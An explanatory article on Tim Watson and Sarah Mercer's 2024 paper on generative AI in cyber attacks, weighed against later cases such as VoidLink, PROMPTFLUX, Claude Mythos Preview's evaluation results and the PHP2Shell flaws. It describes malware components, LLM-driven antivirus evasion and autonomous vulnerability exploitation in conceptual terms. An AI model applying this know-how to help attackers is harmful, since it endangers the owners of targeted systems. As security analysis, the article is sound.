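# Tim Watson on AI and Cyber Attacks

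## Who is Tim Watson, and what has he said in public about AI and cyber attacks?

Tim Watson, a British professor of cyber security, argued in 2024 that generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request) already made it easier to trick people into letting attackers in. He did not think it could yet write sophisticated malicious software on its own, but he expected its role in cyber attacks to grow. He made these arguments in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a paper he wrote with Sarah Mercer, a colleague at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Watson joined the institute in January 2022 to direct its defence and security programme, and he is also a professor at Loughborough University. AI models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in June 2024, so the date of any statement he made on the subject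 matters about as much as its content.

### The terms, and one attack that uses them all

Malware is software written to do harm. Mercer and Watson count viruses, worms, trojans, ransomware, scareware, spyware and adware as malware. They say its aims range from stealing identities and bank details to taking over computers, which an attacker can then use to knock a website offline, mine cryptocurrency or spread disinformation.

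Malware often depends on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how it is set up. Programmers make mistakes and administrators overlook settings, but Mercer and Watson also blame the complexity of software development and tight release schedules. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a specific vulnerability. *Generative AI in Cyber Security* (2024), an earlier and more technical draft by Mercer and Watson, defines a zero-day vulnerability as one that the software's maker does not yet know about, which means defenders have no patch to install. It defines a one-day vulnerability as one that is public but still unpatched.

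Many attacks use social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving someone rather than by breaking software. Phishing, a common form, uses messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to one target. It used to be slow because somebody had to research the target and write a convincing message. Large language models (LLMs), generative AI systems such as GPT-4 and Claude that have learned from large amounts of text and code, can help attackers choose targets and write the messages.

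In a hypothetical attack on a water company, the attacker asks an LLM to write an email to a particular pump engineer in the style of a supplier whose newsletters are online. This is spear-phishing, a form of social engineering. The engineer opens the attached invoice, which contains an exploit for a vulnerability in the company's document reader. The exploit lets the attacker's code run on the engineer's machine, where it installs ransomware, a type of malware that locks files until the victim pays. The LLM only writes the email in this example. In 2024, Watson joined the debate about how many of the other steps AI could take over, and how soon.

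The attacker might not need those other jobs. If the engineer types a password into a fake login page, the attacker can get in without any exploit or malware. CrowdStrike, an American security company, classed 75% of the intrusions it detected in 2023 as malware-free. Mercer and Watson cite that figure and attribute the trend towards such intrusions partly to better antivirus software and partly to the success of phishing, social engineering and brokers who sell access to other people's systems. So the part of an attack where they thought AI was already useful was a significant one.

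### Career, research and funders

In 2018 Watson was directing the Cyber Security Centre at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, according to DIT's *Tim Watson*, a biography for a conference in Denmark. By 2022 he held his chair at Loughborough, ran the university's Cyber Security Centre and was on part-time loan to the Turing Institute. In February 2024 the institute promoted him to Science and Innovation Director for Defence and National Security, according to Loughborough University's *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed...* (2024). The post put him in charge of one of the three "grand challenges" around which the institute had organised its work. The other two were health, and environment and sustainability.

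It is unclear whether he still holds that post. In July 2026, Loughborough University's *Professor Tim Watson*, an undated profile for journalists, still listed him as Director of the university's Cyber Institute and Director of Defence and Security at the Turing. But London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery*, a speaker's biography online in March 2026, lists Jeffery as the Turing's Co-Director of Defence and National Security. Jeffery had a long career in government and is responsible for delivering the institute's AI research to British and allied defence bodies. His title implies a second director, whom London Tech Week does not name. That could be Watson, leading the science while Jeffery leads delivery. Or Watson may have left and the university has not updated its website.

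His research is mostly about defending systems. The biography in the 2024 paper lists projects by funder:

- GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, paid for AI-based synthetic environments and user simulators. These are artificial networks with artificial people on them, the sort of place where a defender can rehearse an attack without risk to a real system.
- The Ministry of Defence paid for work on automated defence, on insider threats (harm from people who already have legitimate access) and on countering improvised explosive devices.
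- The Foreign Office paid for research on smart cities, vehicles and anomaly detection, which means spotting behaviour that departs from the normal pattern.
- The EU funded projects on detecting and combating cyber crime, and UKRI, the main public funder of British research, funded work on protecting critical national infrastructure, the energy, water, transport and health systems that a country depends on.

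He has also consulted for large telecoms, power and transport companies, and he advises parts of the UK government and several professional and standards bodies. The Alan Turing Institute adds that he chaired the Research Excellence Board of PETRAS, a British research centre for the security of internet-connected devices.

Watson has spent more than thirty years around the people who run and protect such systems, which prepares him well to judge whether an attack would work outside a laboratory. He is also close to the state. GCHQ has funded his research, and Mercer and Watson rely at several points on a January 2024 assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. There is no sign that this biased their conclusions, but agreement between Watson and the NCSC is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected sources would be.

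Watson worked on AI long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nearly always to help defenders. Loughborough University's list of his publications from 2010 to 2022 begins with a 2010 conference paper on using artificial neural networks for intrusion detection, which means spotting break-ins from network traffic. In 2011 and 2012, he and his co-authors used self-organising maps, a kind of neural network that places similar records near one another on a grid, to help investigators see patterns in traffic data. Two titles from 2017 cover machine learning for unknown attacks on websites and deep learning for spam detection. None of the titles on the list is about attackers who use AI. The 2024 paper was a change of subject for him because it is about such attackers, but Mercer and Watson still end it by urging defenders to put the pattern recognition and language skills of current AI into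 their own systems.

### What he has said, and when

- The Warwick years, up to about 2021. DIT introduced him in 2018 as "a regular keynote speaker and media commentator on cyber security", so he must have said a good deal in public. No talk or press comment of his about AI from this period has come to light.
- Between 2022 and early 2024. The Turing Institute had him as a speaker at AI UK, its own conference, but its page for him carries only a biography, with no title or summary of a talk.
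- February 2024. On his appointment he told Loughborough University that he looked forward to working with colleagues to "help make the world safer through the application of AI and data science". He was talking about AI as protection. He made no mention of attackers.
- 10 June 2024. He and Mercer published their paper.
- 10 December 2024. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, released a 34-minute podcast episode with Watson and David Wells, a security consultant, as the opening part of ICCT's *The Role of AI in (Counter-)Terrorism*. It introduces AI's role in national security and how AI might change the threats that Europe faces. ICCT's page for the episode has a short description and no transcript.
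- 2025 and 2026. No interview, article or talk by him on AI and cyber attacks has come to light.

The record consists of only one co-written paper that argues a case, one podcast episode, and a sentence or two to a press office. It includes nothing from before ChatGPT on how attackers might use AI, and nothing from 2025 or 2026. Watson often talked to the press, so he may well have made other remarks that are hard to find.

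In June 2024 Watson co-signed the view that generative AI could not find and exploit previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in real systems without human help. In 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Turing Institute research centre that published his paper, opened its annual showcase with a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The centre's director, Alexander Babuta, said there that the model could do this, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* (2026). The article quotes several speakers from the event but does not mention Watson. He may have changed his mind since 2024, or he may think the new evidence is less decisive than it looks, but nothing he has said in public settles which.

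### The 2024 paper as a document

CETaS, which exists to inform British security policy, published *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* as a briefing paper. Mercer and Watson hoped it would help governments decide how much risk to plan for, and help people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Mercer, the first author, is a principal researcher who works on generative AI and on systems in which many AI agents interact. The two do not say who wrote which part, so it is fair to assume that Watson endorses the whole paper, but not to attribute any single sentence to him alone.

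The paper carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Turing Institute or anyone else, so it is not a statement of institute policy, even though one of its authors was a director there. It is not quite an outside view either, because the institute's Defence and National Security Grand Challenge, which Watson was running at the time, funded it, and the three people the authors thank for feedback were colleagues.

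Mercer and Watson ran no experiments. They reviewed academic research and "grey literature", which means reports, company blogs and other material published outside journals. They set out no rule for choosing their sources. The 52 footnotes include the NCSC's assessment, CrowdStrike's annual threat report, many preprints, a Microsoft post on how known hacking groups were using LLMs, two LinkedIn articles, posts on X and a programmer's Reddit comment about AI coding tools. Much of the newest material in early 2024 was in places like these, and Mercer and Watson do check some of it. For example, they cite a group of researchers who reported that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws, and they set a published rebuttal beside the claim. Their review is still limited by the tests available when they wrote it, which were of GPT-4 and models of its generation.

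Watson and Mercer asked whether generative AI could autonomously create novel malware that exploits previously unknown vulnerabilities and can also get past state-of-the-art defences. Failing any one of these requirements is enough for a "no", so the wording matters to anyone who wants to hold Watson to that answer. AI could still greatly help an attacker who does the part it can't, and they thought it already helped somewhat.

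Mercer has put the unedited draft on her own website, and in one place it is bolder than the version CETaS published. Mercer and Watson recalled there how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 with a move no human would have considered. If something similar happened with malware that attackers mass-produce, they wrote, AI might begin to invent new kinds of attack without expert help. The published version omits AlphaGo and includes only the more modest idea that a model that generates enough malware might hit on something new and damaging by accident, because of the volume and not any special ability. The published version is the better guide to what Watson was prepared to sign, since he and Mercer released it as finished.

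## Can AI write sophisticated malware on its own?

In June 2024, Mercer and Watson answered "not yet". AI has since written nearly all the code of at least one advanced piece of malware, but a capable developer directed and tested that work. There is still no clear public case of an AI system producing sophisticated, well-hidden malware without human guidance.

### Six parts that have to work together

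Mercer and Watson started by breaking malware down into six parts:

- Delivery and installation. The code gets onto a machine because a user runs it, because it exploits a known vulnerability, or because it comes along with legitimate software.
- Higher privileges. The code gains permissions that it should not have, or escapes from a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can touch.
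- Persistence and stealth. It stays on the machine without setting off antivirus software.
- Payload. This part does the harm, for example by stealing, deleting or encrypting data.
- Command and control. A link to the attacker's server carries stolen data out and brings orders in.
- Resistance to analysis. The code is hard for a security researcher to take apart.

In the water company example, the invoice is the delivery and the file-locking is the payload. An LLM's training data probably included examples of all six parts, since hacker forums, security blogs, academic papers and vulnerability reports are full of them. A model could therefore write code for any one part on request. But when Mercer and Watson asked in the draft whether a model could create malware by itself, they answered "Likely not – at least, not yet".

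LLMs also struggled with ordinary software in early 2024. People usually had to correct the code, which Mercer and Watson attributed to the models' poor grasp of logical structure and context. So one of their reasons for doubting that AI could write sophisticated malware on its own applied to code in general. That reason no longer holds, because models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their other reasons were more specific to malware.

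### Why the best malware seemed out of reach

One reason was secrecy. Public examples of malware are mostly common and simple, and good collections of malicious code are rare because sharing them is legally risky and dangerous. Some models, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, had extra training on malicious content. Mercer and Watson thought this training covered a wider range of material but still left out the best techniques, which are too valuable for their owners to publish. An exploit can sell for up to $7 million. They added that only states, platform owners and security vendors have access to the most sophisticated malware.

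Writing malware also takes judgement, because it has to balance stealth, security and function, which conflict with each other. Ransomware that locks every file at once does the most damage, for instance, but is also easy to notice. Mercer and Watson thought such choices took foresight and an ability to adapt that LLMs did not have. The reason they gave in the draft was that reasoning and contextual understanding "cannot be achieved with current transformer architectures", meaning the neural network design behind today's LLMs. They softened this in the published version, writing that these abilities cannot be "fully realised" with that design, which leaves room for partial progress.

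The last reason was that the quality of an LLM's output depended on the expertise of the person writing the prompts. Hackers had used ChatGPT to improve existing data-stealing malware and to learn how to write ransomware scripts, though the scripts needed small fixes. All five hacking groups in a Microsoft report had used LLMs to write or refine scripts. In these cases the LLM helped somebody who was already working on an attack. The draft contains a prediction that advanced models "will continue to rely on human expertise", but the published sentence is in the present tense, so it is fair to hold Watson only to the claim that models relied on human expertise in 2024.

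### The detections argument

Mercer and Watson also noted that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since GPT-4's public release in March 2023. They took this as a sign that generative AI could not yet create working malware on its own.

This is weak evidence about good malware, which is built to avoid detection. The source, CrowdStrike's 2024 threat report, also mostly describes 2023, so it covers less than ten months of GPT-4's availability. The popularity of malware-free intrusions suggests another explanation, that an attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to write new malware, with or without AI.

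The argument works better against the fear that AI would greatly increase the amount of malware. If GPT-4 had let thousands of unskilled people write new malware, much of it would have been clumsy, and antivirus companies would have caught it and seen a rise. A few skilled developers quietly using AI would not have caused a noticeable rise.

### What Mercer and Watson expected later

Mercer and Watson gave no dates for their forecasts. They made the forecasts about stealth conditional on AI first being able to write effective code without help.

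Mercer and Watson expected malware that rewrites itself. Antivirus software recognises malware partly by signatures, which are patterns in the code of known samples, and partly by suspicious behaviour, such as a word processor trying to write to protected system files. Code that keeps changing has a better chance of getting past the signatures. They imagined malware that reports on its surroundings to the attacker's server, which tests new versions against simulated antivirus software and sends back improved code. They called this "not only plausible but increasingly feasible". They wrote in the draft that the attacker's server would have to do a lot of processing, but the published version leaves this out.

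They also described malware that examines the system it has reached and writes a payload to suit it, so that it might take financial records from one company and product designs from another. Another possibility was malware that contains its own AI and plans without outside instructions. Malware like this would weaken the protection of air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Defenders trust these networks more partly because an attacker cannot easily send orders into them.

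Less skilled attackers already send malware to huge numbers of people and profit if a few attempts succeed. Mercer and Watson expected these attackers' returns to increase substantially if AI could write, test and send the malware.

### Malware that queries an LLM during an attack

Malware of roughly this kind appeared within about a year. In 2025 Google's threat researchers found malware that uses an LLM while it is running, the first they had seen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes it and lists five malware families with new AI features. The researchers had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

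PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental ones, is close to the self-rewriting malware that Mercer and Watson imagined. Its author designed it to obtain new code from Gemini, Google's LLM, to help it evade antivirus software, and one version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But in the samples that Google studied, the author had switched off the function that updates the code, and the malware could not yet break into a device or network.

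PROMPTSTEAL was less ambitious, but APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. It looked like an image generator while it sent requests to an LLM made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The LLM returned commands for gathering system information and copying documents, which PROMPTSTEAL ran without checking them. This is good evidence that attackers will put an LLM inside live malware, but it does little to show that the LLM gave them a new ability, because a programmer could have written those commands in advance.

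The next examples went a little further. HONESTCUE, which Google described in the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, gets part of its code from Gemini and runs it in memory, so that code leaves no file on the disk. Google thought it was probably a trial by one person or a small group with modest skills, and had not yet seen state-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. The May 2026 edition described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back taps and swipes to carry out, so no human has to supervise each step.

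Malware that relies on somebody else's LLM is vulnerable because the provider can cut off access, as Google did with the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. CLOSEDQUORUM, which the security company Cisco Talos made public in September 2026, partly gets around this. It queries four LLMs before choosing its next action and can carry on if one is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). It still needs an outside connection, so it is not the malware that Mercer and Watson feared on air-gapped networks. Cisco Talos also released a free tool for hunting malware that uses AI, according to Markovic's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

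### Malware that AI wrote

The best evidence that AI can write sophisticated malware is VoidLink, a toolkit for breaking into Linux and cloud systems and staying hidden there. The security company Check Point found it in December 2025. VoidLink has more than 30 add-on modules, and Check Point's researchers first thought a coordinated team had built it over several months, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026).

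In fact, one person probably built VoidLink with an AI coding assistant. The developer had left a folder open on a server, and the files in it revealed how the malware was made. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the developer began in late November 2025 with a small existing codebase and some design ideas. The AI turned these into a detailed plan for three imaginary teams, with schedules and coding standards, and then wrote the code to match. The plan described about 30 weeks of work, but within about a week VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

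Check Point's researchers then gave the recovered plan to a model in the same coding tool, and it produced code that resembled the original. The resemblance makes their account of the authorship much more convincing. Elastic, another security company, analyzed leaked VoidLink source code in *Illuminating VoidLink* and called Check Point's evidence compelling.

VoidLink's record in real attacks is less clear. In its first report on the malware, Check Point Research said the first samples contained leftovers from development and looked like unfinished builds, not a widely deployed tool. VoidLink's reputation for sophistication therefore comes mainly from experts who studied its code.

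Without the open folder, researchers would have treated VoidLink as just another new piece of malware, and probably attributed it to a team. Check Point Research asked how many other advanced frameworks AI had helped to build without leaving such evidence. Nobody knows. The same problem affects Mercer and Watson's argument about detections, because defenders who catch a sample may not be able to tell that AI wrote it.

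The strongest evidence on the other side is Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and looked for them on its customers' computers. It found only 12, and the company's products detected all of them. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think an LLM partly wrote. The rest of the collection was mostly demonstrations, security tests and ordinary malware with an AI brand name on it. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves, so existing defences still work.

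That conclusion is plausible for the samples Unit 42 studied, but the data has limits. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they end five months before VoidLink's developer started work. Unit 42 could also search only for samples that somebody had already found and linked to AI, and its parent company sells the products that detected them.

Two other cases from 2026 show what AI-written code looks like in real operations. Google found Russia-linked malware, used against Ukrainian organisations, that an LLM had padded with harmless code as camouflage. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In another, Google Threat Intelligence Group noted, the LLM had apparently written comments identifying which blocks of code were unused. Such comments make the camouflage easier to spot. In June an intruder who had logged in with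 stolen credentials mapped a company's network with an AI-written script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The script was crude, but because it was a one-off, antivirus software that relied on signatures would have had nothing to match it against, so defenders had to look at what it did instead.

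### Which of the three reasons still hold

States and exploit brokers still have no reason to publish their best code, but their secrecy now matters much less. Check Point mentions no secret collection of malware behind VoidLink, only the small codebase, the design ideas and a commercial coding tool. Mercer and Watson were right that the best malware was missing from the training data, but they overestimated how much this mattered. A model that is good at software in general can build a great deal from public knowledge.

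The point about judgement holds up better, but only partly. AI agents can now link the stages of an attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a 2026 case in which attackers used them to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous attackers will stand out for the software they build around a model to connect such stages, rather than for how many techniques they use. This fits Mercer and Watson's view that combining the parts is the main difficulty.

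In November 2026 Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyber attack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the tools succeeded on their own but gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. The attack seems to lack the balance between stealth and function. The hackers may also have chosen speed deliberately, since an attacker who can finish in hours has less need to stay hidden for months.

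Expertise still makes a large difference. VoidLink's developer knew what to ask for, set the requirements and tested what came back. The intruder with the "FULLY FIXED" script got something much simpler. But much of the expertise behind VoidLink ended up in a written plan, and Check Point's experiment suggests that a model can redo most of the coding from that plan. Check Point's researchers are experts, so they did not show that a beginner could do the same. If a beginner could, many attackers might be able to build such malware from one skilled developer's plan, even if they could not have written the plan themselves.

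## Can AI find and exploit software flaws on its own?

AI can do this in tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has written working exploits for recently patched flaws in the Firefox browser and taken over a simulated company network, both without human help. Mercer and Watson concluded in June 2024 that the AI systems of the time could not do this kind of thing, but newer models can. It is much less clear how well AI would do against an actively defended network.

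### Why so much depended on the answer

Mercer and Watson named two main obstacles to effective AI-written malware: it takes judgement to balance stealth, security and function, and serious malware depends on vulnerabilities. An operating system is designed to stop unfamiliar programs from reading protected files or taking control, and malware often needs a flaw in the system or in an application to get past it. If AI can only use flaws that are already public, a target that installs its updates is fairly safe from it. Such AI would also fail the paper's central test, which was about previously unknown vulnerabilities.

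Mercer and Watson stated the finding more strongly in some places than in others. In their summary they wrote that generative AI cannot identify or exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, with no exception for flaws that are already public. Later they wrote that "it appears" current LLMs cannot do so, and at the end of the chapter they claimed only that AI "cannot yet" do it with novel vulnerabilities. This last version fits their evidence best, because the experiment they examined most closely involved published flaws and its meaning was disputed.

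### GPT-4 and 15 published flaws

That experiment comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built an agent, which is an LLM connected to tools that it can use over many steps, and tested it on 15 vulnerabilities. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue of known flaws, and the last was a database attack from an academic paper. The researchers had to rebuild each vulnerable program in an isolated environment, so they used only open-source software and dropped any flaw they could not reproduce. The sample was therefore small and skewed towards flaws that are easy to reproduce.

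The agent was simple, at 91 lines of code, and could browse websites, search the web, edit files and run programs. Given the CVE description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, although a single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful GPT-4 exploit cost $8.80, compared with about $25 for a human expert's time.

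Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 (7%). Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

### Did GPT-4 work out the attacks or look them up?

Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that the agent had web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. He thought GPT-4 had probably found and run these exploits, which would make it "an intelligent scanner and crawler" rather than a hacker.

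Fang and colleagues partly answered this. Eleven of the flaws they tested (not necessarily the same 11) became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 still exploited nine of them. It could not have memorised those exploits, but it could have searched for them. Mercer and Watson agreed with Rohlf, writing that the agents "most likely searched for the exploit online instead".

Rohlf's explanation probably covers most of the successes, but not all. He found no public exploit for four of the flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least two without any exploit that Rohlf could find. On the other hand, when GPT-4 had no descriptions, it still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. It should have done better if finding the flaw were the only hard part. A description may have helped mainly by giving the agent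 something to search for, or it may also have contained useful details, and five cases are too few to settle the question. Outsiders could not check which pages the agent had opened, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and, Rohlf complained, released no code or outputs either.

An attacker with an unpatched target doesn't care whether a model devised the exploit or looked it up. But the difference matters for predicting what AI will do next, because a model that can only look up exploits is no use against an unpublished flaw.

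In most tests of this kind, the answer may be in the model's training data, because researchers like to use flaws from public databases, where somebody has already confirmed the right answer. Mercer and Watson warned that it is hard to tell whether a model that passes has generalised or has done "approximate retrieval", meaning that it recalled something close enough. Using flaws newer than the training data avoids this problem, and switching off web search stops the model from finding the answer online. Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one of the flaws, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. That is a fairer test, but he reported only one.

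The best test is a flaw that nobody has reported, because the AI cannot look up the answer. Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces an abstract about teams of LLM agents exploiting "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which there means flaws that the agents did not know about in advance. The term usually means flaws unknown even to the software's maker, which is a much harder standard.

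The distinction between reasoning and retrieval may also matter less than it seemed to in 2024. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in April, argues that people find vulnerabilities largely by matching code against known types of bug and then working out whether an attacker can reach them. LLMs have been trained on all the documented types, and they don't get bored. If this is right, a model could find a new flaw by applying old knowledge to code that nobody had checked carefully enough. Joining existing pieces together, which Rohlf thought GPT-4 was good at, would then be a large part of the skill.

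### Fuzzing and other help for experts

Mercer and Watson thought LLMs were already useful to experts looking for vulnerabilities, and fuzzing was one of their main examples. Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input to make it fail. A crash or a freeze often points to a bug, and some bugs are vulnerabilities.

Purely random input doesn't work well on many programs. Software that opens GIF images, for instance, will reject most random data because it doesn't look like a GIF, so the test never reaches the code where the interesting bugs are. Somebody has to write a generator that produces files close enough to real GIFs to be accepted but strange enough to trigger bugs. This takes time and knowledge of the format.

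In March 2024 a researcher gave Claude 3 the full source code of a small library for decoding GIFs and asked it to write a Python program that would generate files to test the library. The generated files ran 92% of the library's lines of code. They exposed four memory safety bugs, which are errors in how a program reads or writes memory, and one input that made the program hang. Attackers can sometimes use memory bugs to run their own code, but Mercer and Watson did not say whether anyone could exploit these four.

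This was a good job for an LLM of that time because mistakes did little harm. A badly formed GIF could still serve as a test, and a crash counted as a finding whether or not the model understood the code. A person still chose the target and asked for the generator. TitanFuzz, another tool in the paper, used an LLM to write test programs for two popular machine learning libraries and covered 30% and 51% more of their code than the best existing fuzzers. ChatAFL used an LLM's knowledge of internet protocol standards to test software that follows them.

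Mercer and Watson were more cautious about penetration testing, in which somebody looks for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. PentestGPT used an LLM to plan the test, write the steps and read the results. It solved most of the easy targets and some of the medium ones, but struggled with hard ones that needed deeper understanding. Mercer and Watson concluded that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities still needed expert human oversight.

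### What newer models can do alone

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking skills of advanced AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. So Mercer and Watson seem to have assessed the models of 2024 about right.

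AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

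The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had been given network access. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, compared the model to a footballer who is brilliant at scoring against teams without a goalkeeper, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*.

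One of the limits AISI reported lasted only about a month. In April Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but nobody knows whether that was a one-time jump.

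AISI built these networks itself, so its results are only indirect evidence about flaws in real software that experts have searched for years. Two other results are closer to what Mercer and Watson asked about:

- Anthropic ran something like a modern version of Fang and colleagues' experiment. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built eight working exploits without help. A patch shows what the developers changed, but not how to attack a browser that lacks the change. In an earlier study by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities of this kind took attackers a month or more to exploit.
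- Anthropic researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, according to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, described downloading the code of a browser, web app or database and then running a "trivial" script.

The second result is hard to explain as retrieval if the flaws were new, and the script suggests the model needed little guidance. Both results come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and sceptics have accused it of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but it makes the 2024 finding look even more out of date, because it means at least two companies have models this capable.

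Mercer and Watson deserve credit for limiting that finding to "current" LLMs and for including the word "yet". They wrote that GPT-4 fell short because of its limited reasoning and training data, but they did not claim that later models would fall short too. They expected AI's role to grow as models and training data improved.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. The security company Calif had found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Wiz, a security company that Google owns, independently found both flaws some weeks later with models from OpenAI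 and Google.

The two companies described AI's part in this differently. Wiz's researchers said the vulnerable code was more than ten years old and that AI had made it possible to turn its weaknesses into a working exploit. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reported their claim that one researcher had done in a week what would once have taken "a world-class team months of work". Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. A small group of PHP's maintainers had known about a bug behind the attack for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

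So PHP2Shell is poor evidence that AI can find serious flaws alone, but very good evidence that it speeds up experts. This fits what Mercer and Watson wrote about LLMs used by experts, on a much larger scale than a GIF library.

Details of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and attackers moved quickly:

- 17 October. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
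- 21 October. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported.
- 22 October. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.
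- 26 October. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had deliberately set up to be easy to attack. There was still no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.
- 28 October. China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

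Some damage was known by the end of October, but much less than many people had feared. One reason is that an exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on about 26 October that the whole industry had spent nearly a week "throwing their token budgets" (money for AI models) at the flaws, and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks were still not happening. Another company, Trail of Bits, said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary server settings, but it had not released it. In December security experts were still arguing over whether the response had been an overreaction, a debate covered in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

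### Old flaws in old equipment

The NCSC's main forecast about AI and critical national infrastructure is that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit publicly known vulnerabilities in legacy technology "at scale" across that infrastructure. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave the forecast in a 2026 lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75% had links to states.

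Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) covered the warning on 3 November. The NCSC, in its announcement *Cyber chief*, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Horne had written in April, after the Mythos tests, that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security.

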